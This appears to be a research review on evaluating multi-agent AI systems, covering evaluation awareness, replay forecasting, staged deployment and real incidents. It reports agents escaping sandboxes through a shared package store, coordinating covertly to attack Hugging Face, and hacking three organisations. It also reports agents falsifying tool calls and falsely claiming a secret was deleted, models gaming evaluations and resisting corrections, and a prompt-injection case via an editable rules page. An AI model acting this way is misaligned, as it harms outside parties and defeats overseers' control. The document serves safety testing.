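Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It could make a group of agents look safer if they behave better during the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that it could also make them look worse, because a model may behave badly once it detects that its actions have no real consequences.

Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them to identify which came from tests. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect discrimination would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an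 upper bound on how well the models would distinguish tests from real use without being asked directly.

Evidence is mixed on whether models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test also refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed its compliance with harmful requests. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that mentioning a test had little causal effect on the behaviour of open-weight reasoning models. In another study it cites, models trained on documents about how evaluations are designed scored as safer without ever mentioning a test. Testers therefore can't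 assume that a model is unaware of a test just because it doesn't mention one.

*SayDo* (2026) provides some evidence from agents that act over several steps. It tests models that control simulated robots. In hazardous tasks where the models' reasoning was visible, they seemed to suspect a test in 19% of single-turn episodes but only 6% of episodes in which they acted, observed the result and acted again. Most of these suspicions came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Suspicion may not explain all of this difference, since the more obviously dangerous tasks could also look more like tests.

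A model can also misjudge what the test is for. In one *SayDo* episode, the model considered that refusing might be correct, decided that the evaluation probably required pouring a liquid, and poured it. The trade publication Forkast reports a similar result from a test of whether GPT-5.6 Sol would deliberately underperform. In about 70% of the samples where the model tried to game the test, it was completely wrong about what the test measured.

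A model's awareness of being tested has already left evaluators without a result. Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to *Scheming research*, the company's list of its assessments of AI models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) appears to describe the same case, and explains that the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a less drastic approach to the company's own audits. Anthropic chose its main case studies from runs in which the model didn't mention a test, but concedes that this is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

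In a long multi-agent run, there are more chances for an agent to suspect that it is being tested. If each of ten agents had a 6% chance of suspecting a test, and the chances were independent, at least one agent would suspect a test in 46% of runs. That agent might then write its suspicion in a shared file, where the others could read it. Testers can search messages and memory files for such remarks and report the results with and without the affected runs.

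If agents behave carefully because they suspect a test, few runs will fail even in the comparison arm, and a good control will appear to add little. Their suspicion may also make a control look better than it is if it relies on agents' judgment, such as asking a second agent to approve payments. But a spending limit in software will refuse the same orders whatever the agents suspect.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

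The best test so far of whether a simulation can forecast behaviour comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed real ChatGPT conversations with a model that was about to replace the one in use. Their method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving its models.
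2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, then count how often each known kind occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, count the same things in real conversations with the new model.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, did the counting. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 replies:

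| Misbehaviour | Old model (GPT-5.2) in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
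| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay predicted that misstatements about tools would more than triple, which is an impressive result (first row). Across three releases, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The forecasts are less accurate than this suggests, because the rates range from about one to several hundred per 100,000. A forecast can be wrong by a factor of three and still place a common problem well above a rare one.

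Comparisons with simpler forecasts are more informative. Among kinds of harmful content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts in OpenAI's usual tests that had made earlier models misbehave. But for GPT-5.4, replay did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed that much, and worse in most of those whose rates hardly changed. Replay therefore seems most useful for detecting that a new model will behave differently.

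Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts and scoring rules in advance, which makes the study more credible. They revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors that had favoured their method, and they don't treat the final comparison with the usual tests as confirmatory.

### The calculator-hacking case

In calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues later found this behaviour by running their automatic search on a simulated deployment of that model, so OpenAI could have used replay to detect it before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and they already knew about the problem when they ran the search.

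The forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would do it was 21 times too low. To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with the same model. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from the real rate had to come from the test environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the software generating replies in the test differed from the software used in the real service, and report that OpenAI has since fixed the problem.

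The rest of this simulation was unusually realistic, down to the users' actual words, yet the forecast was still badly wrong for one behaviour that involved a tool. A simulation of an invented office with invented customers can differ from deployment in many more ways.

### Awareness and imitated tools in the replay study

Replay made the test much harder to recognise. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of records from ordinary evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Williams and colleagues also measured open remarks about being tested and "metagaming", OpenAI's term for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task. Replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones on all three measures.

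In this comparison, GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations, whereas a new model has to continue a conversation that an older model began. Li and colleagues found that records from some model families look more like real use than records from others, and that this difference remained even after another model had rewritten the last nine messages. But the GPT-5.4 forecasts, which used an older model's conversations, predicted 2.7 remarks about being tested per 100,000 replies. The observed rate was 2.2, so the older history doesn't seem to have made that prediction much less accurate.

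To study agents that use tools, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A model imitated the tools' responses using the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses and read-only access to online services. Another model then tried to tell real sessions from imitated ones. It mistook the imitation for the real session 11.6% of the time without these resources and 49.5% with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Both models were GPT-5.4, so they may have overlooked the same flaws. The study also gives forecasts for GPT-5.5 in these sessions but no observed rates to check them against.

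Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error with WildChat was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. A company that has no records of its own yet may do better with old records from elsewhere than with invented ones.

### Does replay work for a group of agents?

Replay works well for testing a chatbot because the test ends after one reply. In a group of agents, each reply affects the messages that follow, so the recorded conversation soon no longer applies. Suppose a new model's reply differs enough to change the next message in 5% of turns, and these changes are independent. The chance that the recording still applies after *n* turns is 0.95ⁿ, or about 60% after ten turns and 8% after fifty.

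Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated more than one turn in early experiments. This is probably weak evidence about groups of agents, because they counted misbehaviour that is visible in a single reply. A wrong payment that develops over three handoffs between agents may not be visible in any one message.

A developer can still replay a single handoff between agents. The insurer could take real messages from its intake agent, give them to a new assessment agent and count how often it misreads them. This is close to what OpenAI did and should work about as well, provided the intake agent stays the same. If the intake agent is also getting a new model, the recorded messages come from a version that will no longer be in use.

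To study longer chains, the developer can load a saved state from real use and let the whole group of agents continue in simulation. The first run should use the existing agents, for the same reason that Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 with itself. If the simulation can't reproduce the failure rate of the group the company already runs, its forecast for a new group deserves little trust.

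A search of research papers in late 2026 found no study that compares a multi-agent simulation's predictions with the same system's behaviour in use. This is the central gap in the evidence for the method. Some controls have worked in simulations, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much of that benefit remains after deployment.

Two other papers address the question indirectly. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) reports on six agents that its reliability model monitored in real use for 15 days. The agents ran independently, so the study couldn't test failures caused by messages between them. However, five of them deteriorated almost simultaneously in one incident, which shows that agents can fail together without communicating. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) warns that common checks on simulated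 societies reward plausible text, which is not evidence that the agents behave as real people or organisations would.

### Calibration against real records

One way to address the validity problem is to calibrate the simulation by adjusting it until its results match records of real use. Robotics engineers have done this for years, and *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) argues that agent developers should borrow their methods instead of treating the problem as new. One method, domain randomisation, varies the simulation's settings so that success doesn't depend on a single guess about the real world. Another, grounded action transformation, changes how actions work in the simulator until their effects match those of real actions. The insurer could vary how long its simulated tools take to respond, and adjust its simulated payment service until it rejects payments as often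 as the real one.

Calibration is the strongest available reply because the developer can check the result. Suppose the insurer's simulation predicts that agents will misread 2% of claims, but the logs show that they misread 6%. The insurer can then look for the cause of the error. It should check the corrected simulation against a later month of logs, because a simulation adjusted to fit one month will match that month even if it predicts others badly.

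The correction for one failure can't be applied to another, though. In the GPT-5.4 study, the same pipeline produced a forecast for violent wrongdoing that was exactly right and one for calculator hacking that was 21 times too low. Logs also contain few examples of the rare failures that matter most, and none of the failures that nobody noticed. A company launching its first group of agents has no logs from that group.

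### Multiplying by a safety factor

Reid and colleagues suggest a simpler adjustment, which is to multiply the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor:

estimated rate in use = *p* × *n*

Here *p* is the failure rate in simulation and *n* is the safety factor, which should be larger when the developer has less confidence in the simulation. If 2% of runs fail and the factor is 5, the estimate is 10%. No measurement determines the right factor, so one developer could choose 2 and estimate 4% while another chooses 20 and estimates 40%, and neither could show that the other is wrong.

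The GPT-5.4 forecasts give a rough idea of how large a factor would have been needed. A factor of 2 would have been enough for 15 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and a factor of 5 for 19. The remaining kind, calculator hacking, needed a factor of 21. These figures are for one chatbot and its real users' messages, so a group of agents in an invented world could easily need a larger factor.

Multiplying the simulated failure rate by a factor is also useless when the simulation shows no failures, because the result is still zero. The developer should instead multiply the upper bound on the failure rate. After 60 runs without a failure, that bound is 4.9%, and a factor of 5 raises it to about 24%.

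Comparisons between arms depend less on how accurately the simulation estimates the rate of harm. The insurer's safeguards cut harmful runs from 20% to 5%, and if both rates are wrong by the same factor, the fourfold reduction still holds. But the error could differ between arms. If real fraudsters learn to write letters that satisfy the structured form, the simulation will underestimate harm mainly in the arm with safeguards.

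A safety factor is a reasonable planning margin, for example when deciding how many staff should be ready to correct wrong payments, but it is not evidence that the system meets a particular failure rate.

### Moving from simulation to real use in stages

Reid and colleagues' main answer is staged testing, with full deployment under monitoring as a fourth stage after the simulation, sandbox and pilot. Each stage tests the assumptions of the one before, while mistakes are still limited and reversible. They advise investigating any discrepancy before going further, but don't set numerical limits, because what counts as an acceptable risk depends on the organisation. The insurer could adopt rules like these:

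| Step | What should permit it | What should stop it or send the group back |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation to sandbox | The control beats the comparison arm on reserved scenarios, and useful work stays within the agreed limit | The benefit disappears when the developer rewords the agents' instructions without changing their meaning |
| Sandbox to pilot | The result holds with the real message software, delays and restarts, and staff have practised shutdown and rollback | An agent gets around a permission limit, or a restart erases something that a control needs |
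| Pilot to full deployment | Observed rates match the forecasts, with human reviewers at their planned workload | A new kind of failure appears, or a known one is more frequent than forecast |
| Continued deployment | Failure rates stay within limits set in advance | A rate exceeds its limit, or staff can't explain an incident |

The insurer can test its forecasts in the pilot, but the pilot may be too short to show a rare failure, so the insurer should also forecast common events. Suppose the simulation predicts that the software will return 5% of forms, and the pilot handles 400 claims. The insurer should expect about 20 returned forms, though the number would usually vary between 12 and 28 by chance. If the software returns 45, the simulation is wrong about the handoffs. If it returns only three, the insurer should also investigate, because the check may have stopped working.

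Reid and colleagues note that the extra human oversight in a pilot can hide coordination problems that emerge when people oversee the system less. A developer can reduce oversight gradually during the pilot and watch for these problems, instead of removing most of it at full deployment.

The developer should write the rules before seeing the results, since a team that has spent months on a system will be inclined to find reasons to continue. For example, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a failure detector for a working agent system. The published protocol includes "flip criteria" registered in advance, and the detector can be switched between "shadow" and "on". In shadow mode, a detector typically records what it would have flagged without affecting the system, so operators can judge it on real events at little risk.

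Going back a stage, such as from limited use to testing, should be a normal part of the process. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a long-running model that, during limited use inside the company, failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole task histories and then restored limited access. Returning to testing was useful because the new tests were based on observed failures, whereas the model would probably have passed the old tests again.

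### Which changes call for a new test?

A test result applies to the system that the developer tested, and even a small change in the wording of an agent's instructions can change its behaviour. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 agents through 1,072 scenarios twice. The first version included a short passage telling the agent that it was trusted to work independently. The second instead prohibited actions outside normal operations and told the agent to consider the risks of its own actions. Agents showed less unsafe behaviour in the second version in most of the risk areas tested. The tests used single agents in episodes of at most four turns, and one model wrote the scenarios, played the attacker and acted as the main judge, so the effect may be a different size in a group of agents.

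Repeating every test after every edit would be too expensive. The developer can keep a small set of scenarios for minor changes and save the full test for larger ones:

- A new model for any agent calls for the full test, even if the new model is safer on its own. The other agents will receive different messages from it.
- New tools, wider permissions or different memory software call for a new test of every control that they could bypass.
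- A reworded prompt calls for the small set first, then the full test if the results change.
- More agents, or agents from a new outside organisation, call for new runs with the larger or more varied group.
- A change to the safety control itself calls for scenarios that the developer didn't use to design the change.

Some changes happen without the developer's involvement, such as when customers start asking about different things or a supplier replaces its agent. In the GPT-5 data, rates of misbehaviour typically varied more within one model's period of use than from one model to the next, although changes to OpenAI's instructions may explain part of this. The insurer should therefore schedule some retests by date, using recent records to update the simulated claims.

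### Official guidance in late 2026

The Australian government published the second study by Reid and colleagues on 10 August 2026 as non-binding guidance. The study offers an analytical framework but no policy recommendations, and its disclaimer says that publication doesn't commit the government to a particular course of action. It lists multi-agent evaluation among the gaps in method that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill, so companies can't yet follow it as a testing standard.

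The study also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which is backed by more than 30 countries. According to that report, agents' failures are especially risky because people have fewer chances to intervene, and interactions between agents add further risks. The report assesses the science and doesn't prescribe tests.

Companies can also use ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, which Reid and colleagues followed in 2025. It separates analyzing a risk from deciding whether to accept it. Simulation is part of the analysis. Even if a forecast of one wrong payment in a thousand ten-day periods is well calibrated, the insurer must still decide whether that rate is acceptable and who will compensate the customers if the forecast is wrong.

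## What have live trials and real incidents shown that simulations did not?

Live trials and incidents are the nearest substitutes for a study that compares a multi-agent simulation's predictions with how the same system behaved in use, which is missing. In a live trial, agents work with real email, websites and people. In an incident, they reach real systems that nobody meant them to reach. These sources lack a comparison arm, but they contain situations that no simulation designer thought to include.

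### Six agents and twenty researchers

Shapira et al. followed six agents in February 2026, four using Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two using Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with an email account, a chat server, long-term memory and unrestricted use of the command line, and could rewrite its own instructions. The agents were less independent than this setup suggests, because the timers that should have woken them often failed and people started most of their actions.

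Seven of the eleven published cases are mainly about an agent's dealings with people or with the company that supplied its model. For example, an agent called Jarvis refused to give a stranger its owner's social security number, but when the same stranger asked for the full email, Jarvis sent the whole thing, including the number and the owner's bank details. Another agent, Ash, agreed to keep a stranger's secret but had no tool for deleting the email that contained it, so it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner could still read the message on the email provider's website.

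Testing an agent's identity check in only one channel can make it appear to work when it fails in another. In one case, a researcher changed his display name to that of Ash's owner. Ash detected that the account number was different and refused his requests. When he opened a new private channel under the same name, Ash had no record of the earlier exchange, accepted him as its owner, and followed his instructions to delete its memory files and hand over administrative access.

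A simulation could have produced all of these failures. A simulated inbox could hold a fake bank number, and a script could change a display name. The trial added twenty people who kept trying things, some of which the writer of a scripted test would probably have missed.

### What went wrong between the agents

The other four cases involve contact between agents or messages that an agent spread to others. In one, a researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages with a thought and a follow-up question. They were still following that instruction nine days later. The exchange had used only about 60,000 tokens, but nothing in the system would have ended it, and Flux had set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely.

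Agents in a controlled setting can also fail to stop. Kozobarich describes an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall in which agents wrote a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating the process than making policy.

Flux also mistook its own messages in a shared channel for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two. Ash worked out what was happening but didn't intervene. Flux sorted out the confusion after about six minutes.

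The most serious case began when a researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a set of rules stored on a web page that the researcher could edit. He later added new rules, and Ash then tried to persuade other agents to shut down, removed people from the chat server, and gave another agent a link to the rules without being asked. A filter that checked the page only when Ash adopted the rules would have found nothing wrong, just as the procurement agent's spending limit was correct on the first day.

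The same openness between agents can be useful. In another case, one agent taught a second to download research papers on a machine with a different setup, and the two worked through the errors together. A control that blocked all advice between agents would also have prevented this exchange.

### Attacks that failed

Shapira et al. also describe five attempts that didn't go as the researchers expected. An agent refused to pass on hostile instructions hidden in encoded text and in an image. It also resisted more than 14 variations of fake system commands. Agents refused to forge an email's sender and to alter stored bank details. In another case, without being told to confer, an agent called Doug warned another, Mira, that a researcher's requests looked like manipulation, and the two agreed to be more careful.

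The fifth success is doubtful. A researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claimed to be their owner and said an impostor had taken over his accounts. Both agents rejected the story, but they checked it by contacting the account the impostor had supposedly taken. They treated their agreement as extra confirmation, although both relied on the same account. They were right to reject the story, but they would probably have rejected it even if it had been true.

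These cases can't provide failure rates. Several researchers tried to pass as Ash's owner and failed before one succeeded, and the team didn't document every failed attempt. Without a count of attempts, one success could mean a failure rate of one in five or one in 500. The researchers also changed their methods as they learned, so the attempts weren't repeated trials of the same thing. Shapira et al. say they wanted to establish that the weaknesses exist. Microsoft's study of an agent network has the same limitation. A developer can still measure failure rates by turning each case into a scenario and running it many times with and without a control.

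### The contact list that never existed

The best-known failure in the AI Village happened without an attacker. In May and June 2025, the agents were trying to write a story and celebrate it in person with 100 people. According to AI Village's own account, *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create an empty file with the list's name. All four agents then searched for the contacts for four days, while several people repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk.

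The belief may have lasted longer than four days. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline with a summary written by a language model, places the discovery on day 63 of the Village. On day 73, an organiser was still telling the agents that they hadn't lost any sign-ups. He thought one agent had made up the loss and the others had recorded it in their memories.

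Apparent evidence for the invented list accumulated as the agents looked for it. They first found a file with the right name, and later o3 reported digital fingerprints for files that weren't there. Each agent could cite something another agent had written as evidence.

Human correction is also a safety control, and it was weak here. A correction arrived as a message in a busy chat, while the false claim was in memory files that the software gave the agents at the start of every session. Editing those files would probably have worked better than telling the agents they were wrong.

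Newer models have had similar trouble. In a later game in the Village, agents voted out another agent that had had a technical fault. An administrator explained the fault, but they let the vote stand, and one of them recorded that the removed agent had falsely claimed a platform problem. Kozobarich notes that the agents usually accept human corrections but tend to resist those that contradict the group's recorded history. She also cites a controlled experiment in which agents adopted a false claim as memory after other agents had argued for it. The experiment reproduces the spread of a false belief but not the resistance to correction seen in the Village. Nobody has measured how common that resistance is.

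Much larger live communities exist, such as Moltbook, a social network for agents that had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of its launch, according to Shapira et al. That count doesn't measure how often the agents mislead each other. The two trials weren't isolated from such communities. After Ash wiped its email setup, it wrote about it on Moltbook, and an agent from outside the study put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing a password.

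### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart jointly attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes for ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software weaknesses. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from the records of about 1,300 agent runs. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

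The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents given these tasks looked for other ways to pass, and one found that it could leave messages in a software package store that the sandboxes shared. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the store as a message board. About 1,200 agents eventually sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the test was scored.

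The agents divided the work. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part in it, although their reasoning showed that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task.

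No simulation of ten agents could have shown this. Project Sid was about as large but far shorter.

The attack also rested on a false belief. Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the answers. But after reading the benchmark's paper, they thought an automated scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained that way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this scorer, which OpenAI wasn't using. Their belief was more reasonable than the one about the Village's mailing list, since it came from a real document, but the message board spread it in much the same way.

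Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI and needed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the material. It made errors that they didn't catch for some time. The messages were also hard to understand without a lot of context, much like the jargon in Emergence World 2. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more dependable than the explanations of why particular agents acted. OpenAI could remove confidential details, but the investigators report that, apart from the removals marked in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

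### Which safeguards failed?

OpenAI describes several failures in its technical report, most of which began well before July. The barrier between agents was already weak in May. Many sandboxes used the same package store with the same login details, so agents could leave each other notes without breaking into anything. The barrier to the internet also depended on that store, which had previously unknown flaws that agents used to reach the internet.

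The alarms partly worked. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to agents that were using the store as a message board. The on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents crashed the store. OpenAI removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents found a new way to leave messages. OpenAI had trained some of the agents while an earlier message board was open, so clearing the old messages may not have removed the habit.

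OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on warning signs. OpenAI concedes only that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. It attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Agents had already used message boards in May and June, though the attack itself may have been rare.

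OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. It later found that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. Its automatic review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, but OpenAI tried that system on runs it already knew were bad, so the results can't show how many false alarms it would raise. Wijk and colleagues didn't assess the safeguards.

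OpenAI concludes that each security goal needs several independent controls. As with agents that check each other's work, extra controls help only if they don't all fail together. For example, three controls that depend on the same package store can all fail if that store fails.

### Three more organisations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, or about one in 23,500, according to The State of AI, a website that summarised the findings. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions.

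These agents didn't have to break out because a configuration error had left internet access available after a misunderstanding with a testing partner (Valverde, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*). According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, the models exploited basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. The models' instructions described a fictional scenario in which someone had hidden secret information on another machine.

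The figure of one in 23,500 doesn't measure how likely Claude is to attack a real company when it has the opportunity, since many of the runs may have given it no reason to look outside the test environment. The fictional scenario may matter more, because an agent that mistakes a real company's server for part of the exercise has less reason to hold back. Testers usually worry about the opposite problem, that an agent will behave too well when it recognises a test.

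### Checking the isolation

A sandbox is a safety control, so a developer should test it like any other. One simple method is to have a harmless script try to breach it before each run. The script tries to contact an outside address that the tester owns, and tries to leave a note where another run could read it. If either attempt succeeds, the run doesn't start.

This check would probably have caught the open connection in Anthropic's tests. It might also have caught OpenAI's shared store in May, when agents could leave notes there without exploiting a flaw. But it would not have found the unknown flaws that later let agents reach the internet. To find those, a developer needs a skilled attacker with time to search, who may still miss some. OpenAI's repairs lasted about two days before agents found another way to communicate. Checking the isolation is worthwhile but can't guarantee that it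 will hold, so the developer also has to limit the damage agents could do outside.

Broken isolation also spoils the measurement, because runs that exchange messages no longer provide independent evidence.

### The cost of a live connection

The realism of a live trial can cause trouble for people outside it. Over two weeks, four Claude agents in the AI Village tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, according to AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*. Most of the emails contained errors or fabrications. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had also invented most of the addresses. The software developer Simon Willison describes a man's anger at receiving an unrequested thank-you email from a Village agent.

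Agents can also make false claims about real organisations. When the charity Heifer International politely turned down a benefits checker that the agents had built, the agents recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful. Kozobarich reports that by the end of the campaign they were telling people that the charity's teams used the tool to check eligibility for more than 100 million people.

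Avoiding live connections would not have been enough for OpenAI. Agents got out of the sandbox through its package store, an internal service that let them install software without contacting the internet directly. Nobody had added the store to make the test more realistic. Every link to something outside the sandbox needs as much scrutiny as a live connection, including links that exist only for convenience.

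Much of the realism is available without letting agents change anything outside, as OpenAI's imitation of coding sessions showed. A group of agents will still have to meet real people at some stage, but that should happen deliberately and with people who have agreed to it. In general terms, a safe test setup needs:

- No outside connection unless the test requires one, with software and documents copied in beforehand.
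- Separate storage and login details for each run, so that agents can communicate only through the channels under test.
- Invented data and accounts, with no working passwords to real services.
- Records that agents can't alter. In the Hugging Face incident, agents had falsified some of their tool calls in about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, mostly as small experiments.
- Alarms that reach someone with the authority to stop every run, and clear rules for when to do it.
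- Limits on time and spending, and a way for an agent to report that a task is impossible without losing by it.
- A new check of the isolation after every repair, new tool or change of model.

### Where each failure has appeared

The next table compares the evidence across settings. Most failures seen in live use have at least a partial counterpart in simulation. Live trials and incidents mainly added scale, people who ignored alarms or couldn't get a correction accepted, and weaknesses in the test environment itself. A dash in the table may mean only that nobody looked for that failure. Short tests can't reveal a failure that takes a week to develop, and incident investigators tend to concentrate on what caused the incident.

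| Failure | Short simulation or test | Simulation lasting weeks | Live trial | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread handoff | Task records collected by Cemri and colleagues | — | Request to find a list produces an empty file (AI Village) | — |
| Spread of a false belief | Damaged messages in Zhou and colleagues' runs | False shutdown report in Emergence World 2 | List of 93 contacts (AI Village) | Belief in a scorer that reads agents' records (Wijk and colleagues) |
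| Agreement without independent checks | Conformity experiments by Weng and colleagues | 98% approval in Emergence's first Claude town | Two agents rely on the same suspect account (Shapira et al.) | — |
| Language that outsiders can't follow | — | Jargon in Emergence World 2 | — | Message-board entries (Wijk and colleagues) |
| Leak of private information | Meeting tasks by Mireshghallah et al. | Phishing test in Emergence World 2 | Unredacted email with bank details (Shapira et al.) | Stolen login details shared between agents (OpenAI) |
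| Spread of a hostile message | *Prompt Infection* | Phishing test in Emergence World 2 | Altered rules passed to another agent (Shapira et al.); Microsoft's agent network | — |
| Joining in harmful group behaviour | Fukui's residential facility | Vote to "kill" an agent in Emergence World 2 | False accusation in Microsoft's agent network | About 700 agents join an attack (Wijk and colleagues) |
| False account of an agent's own state or actions | — | Agents with credits claim to have none | "Deleted" secret still in the mailbox (Shapira et al.) | Falsified tool calls (Wijk and colleagues) |
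| Work with no stopping point | Hall's growing constitution (Kozobarich) | — | Nine-day exchange between two agents (Shapira et al.) | Traffic that crashed the package store (OpenAI) |
| Unplanned contact with the outside | — | Claude town keeps seeking outside contact despite a ban | Does not apply, since the agents had outside access by design | Hugging Face (OpenAI); three other organisations (Anthropic) |
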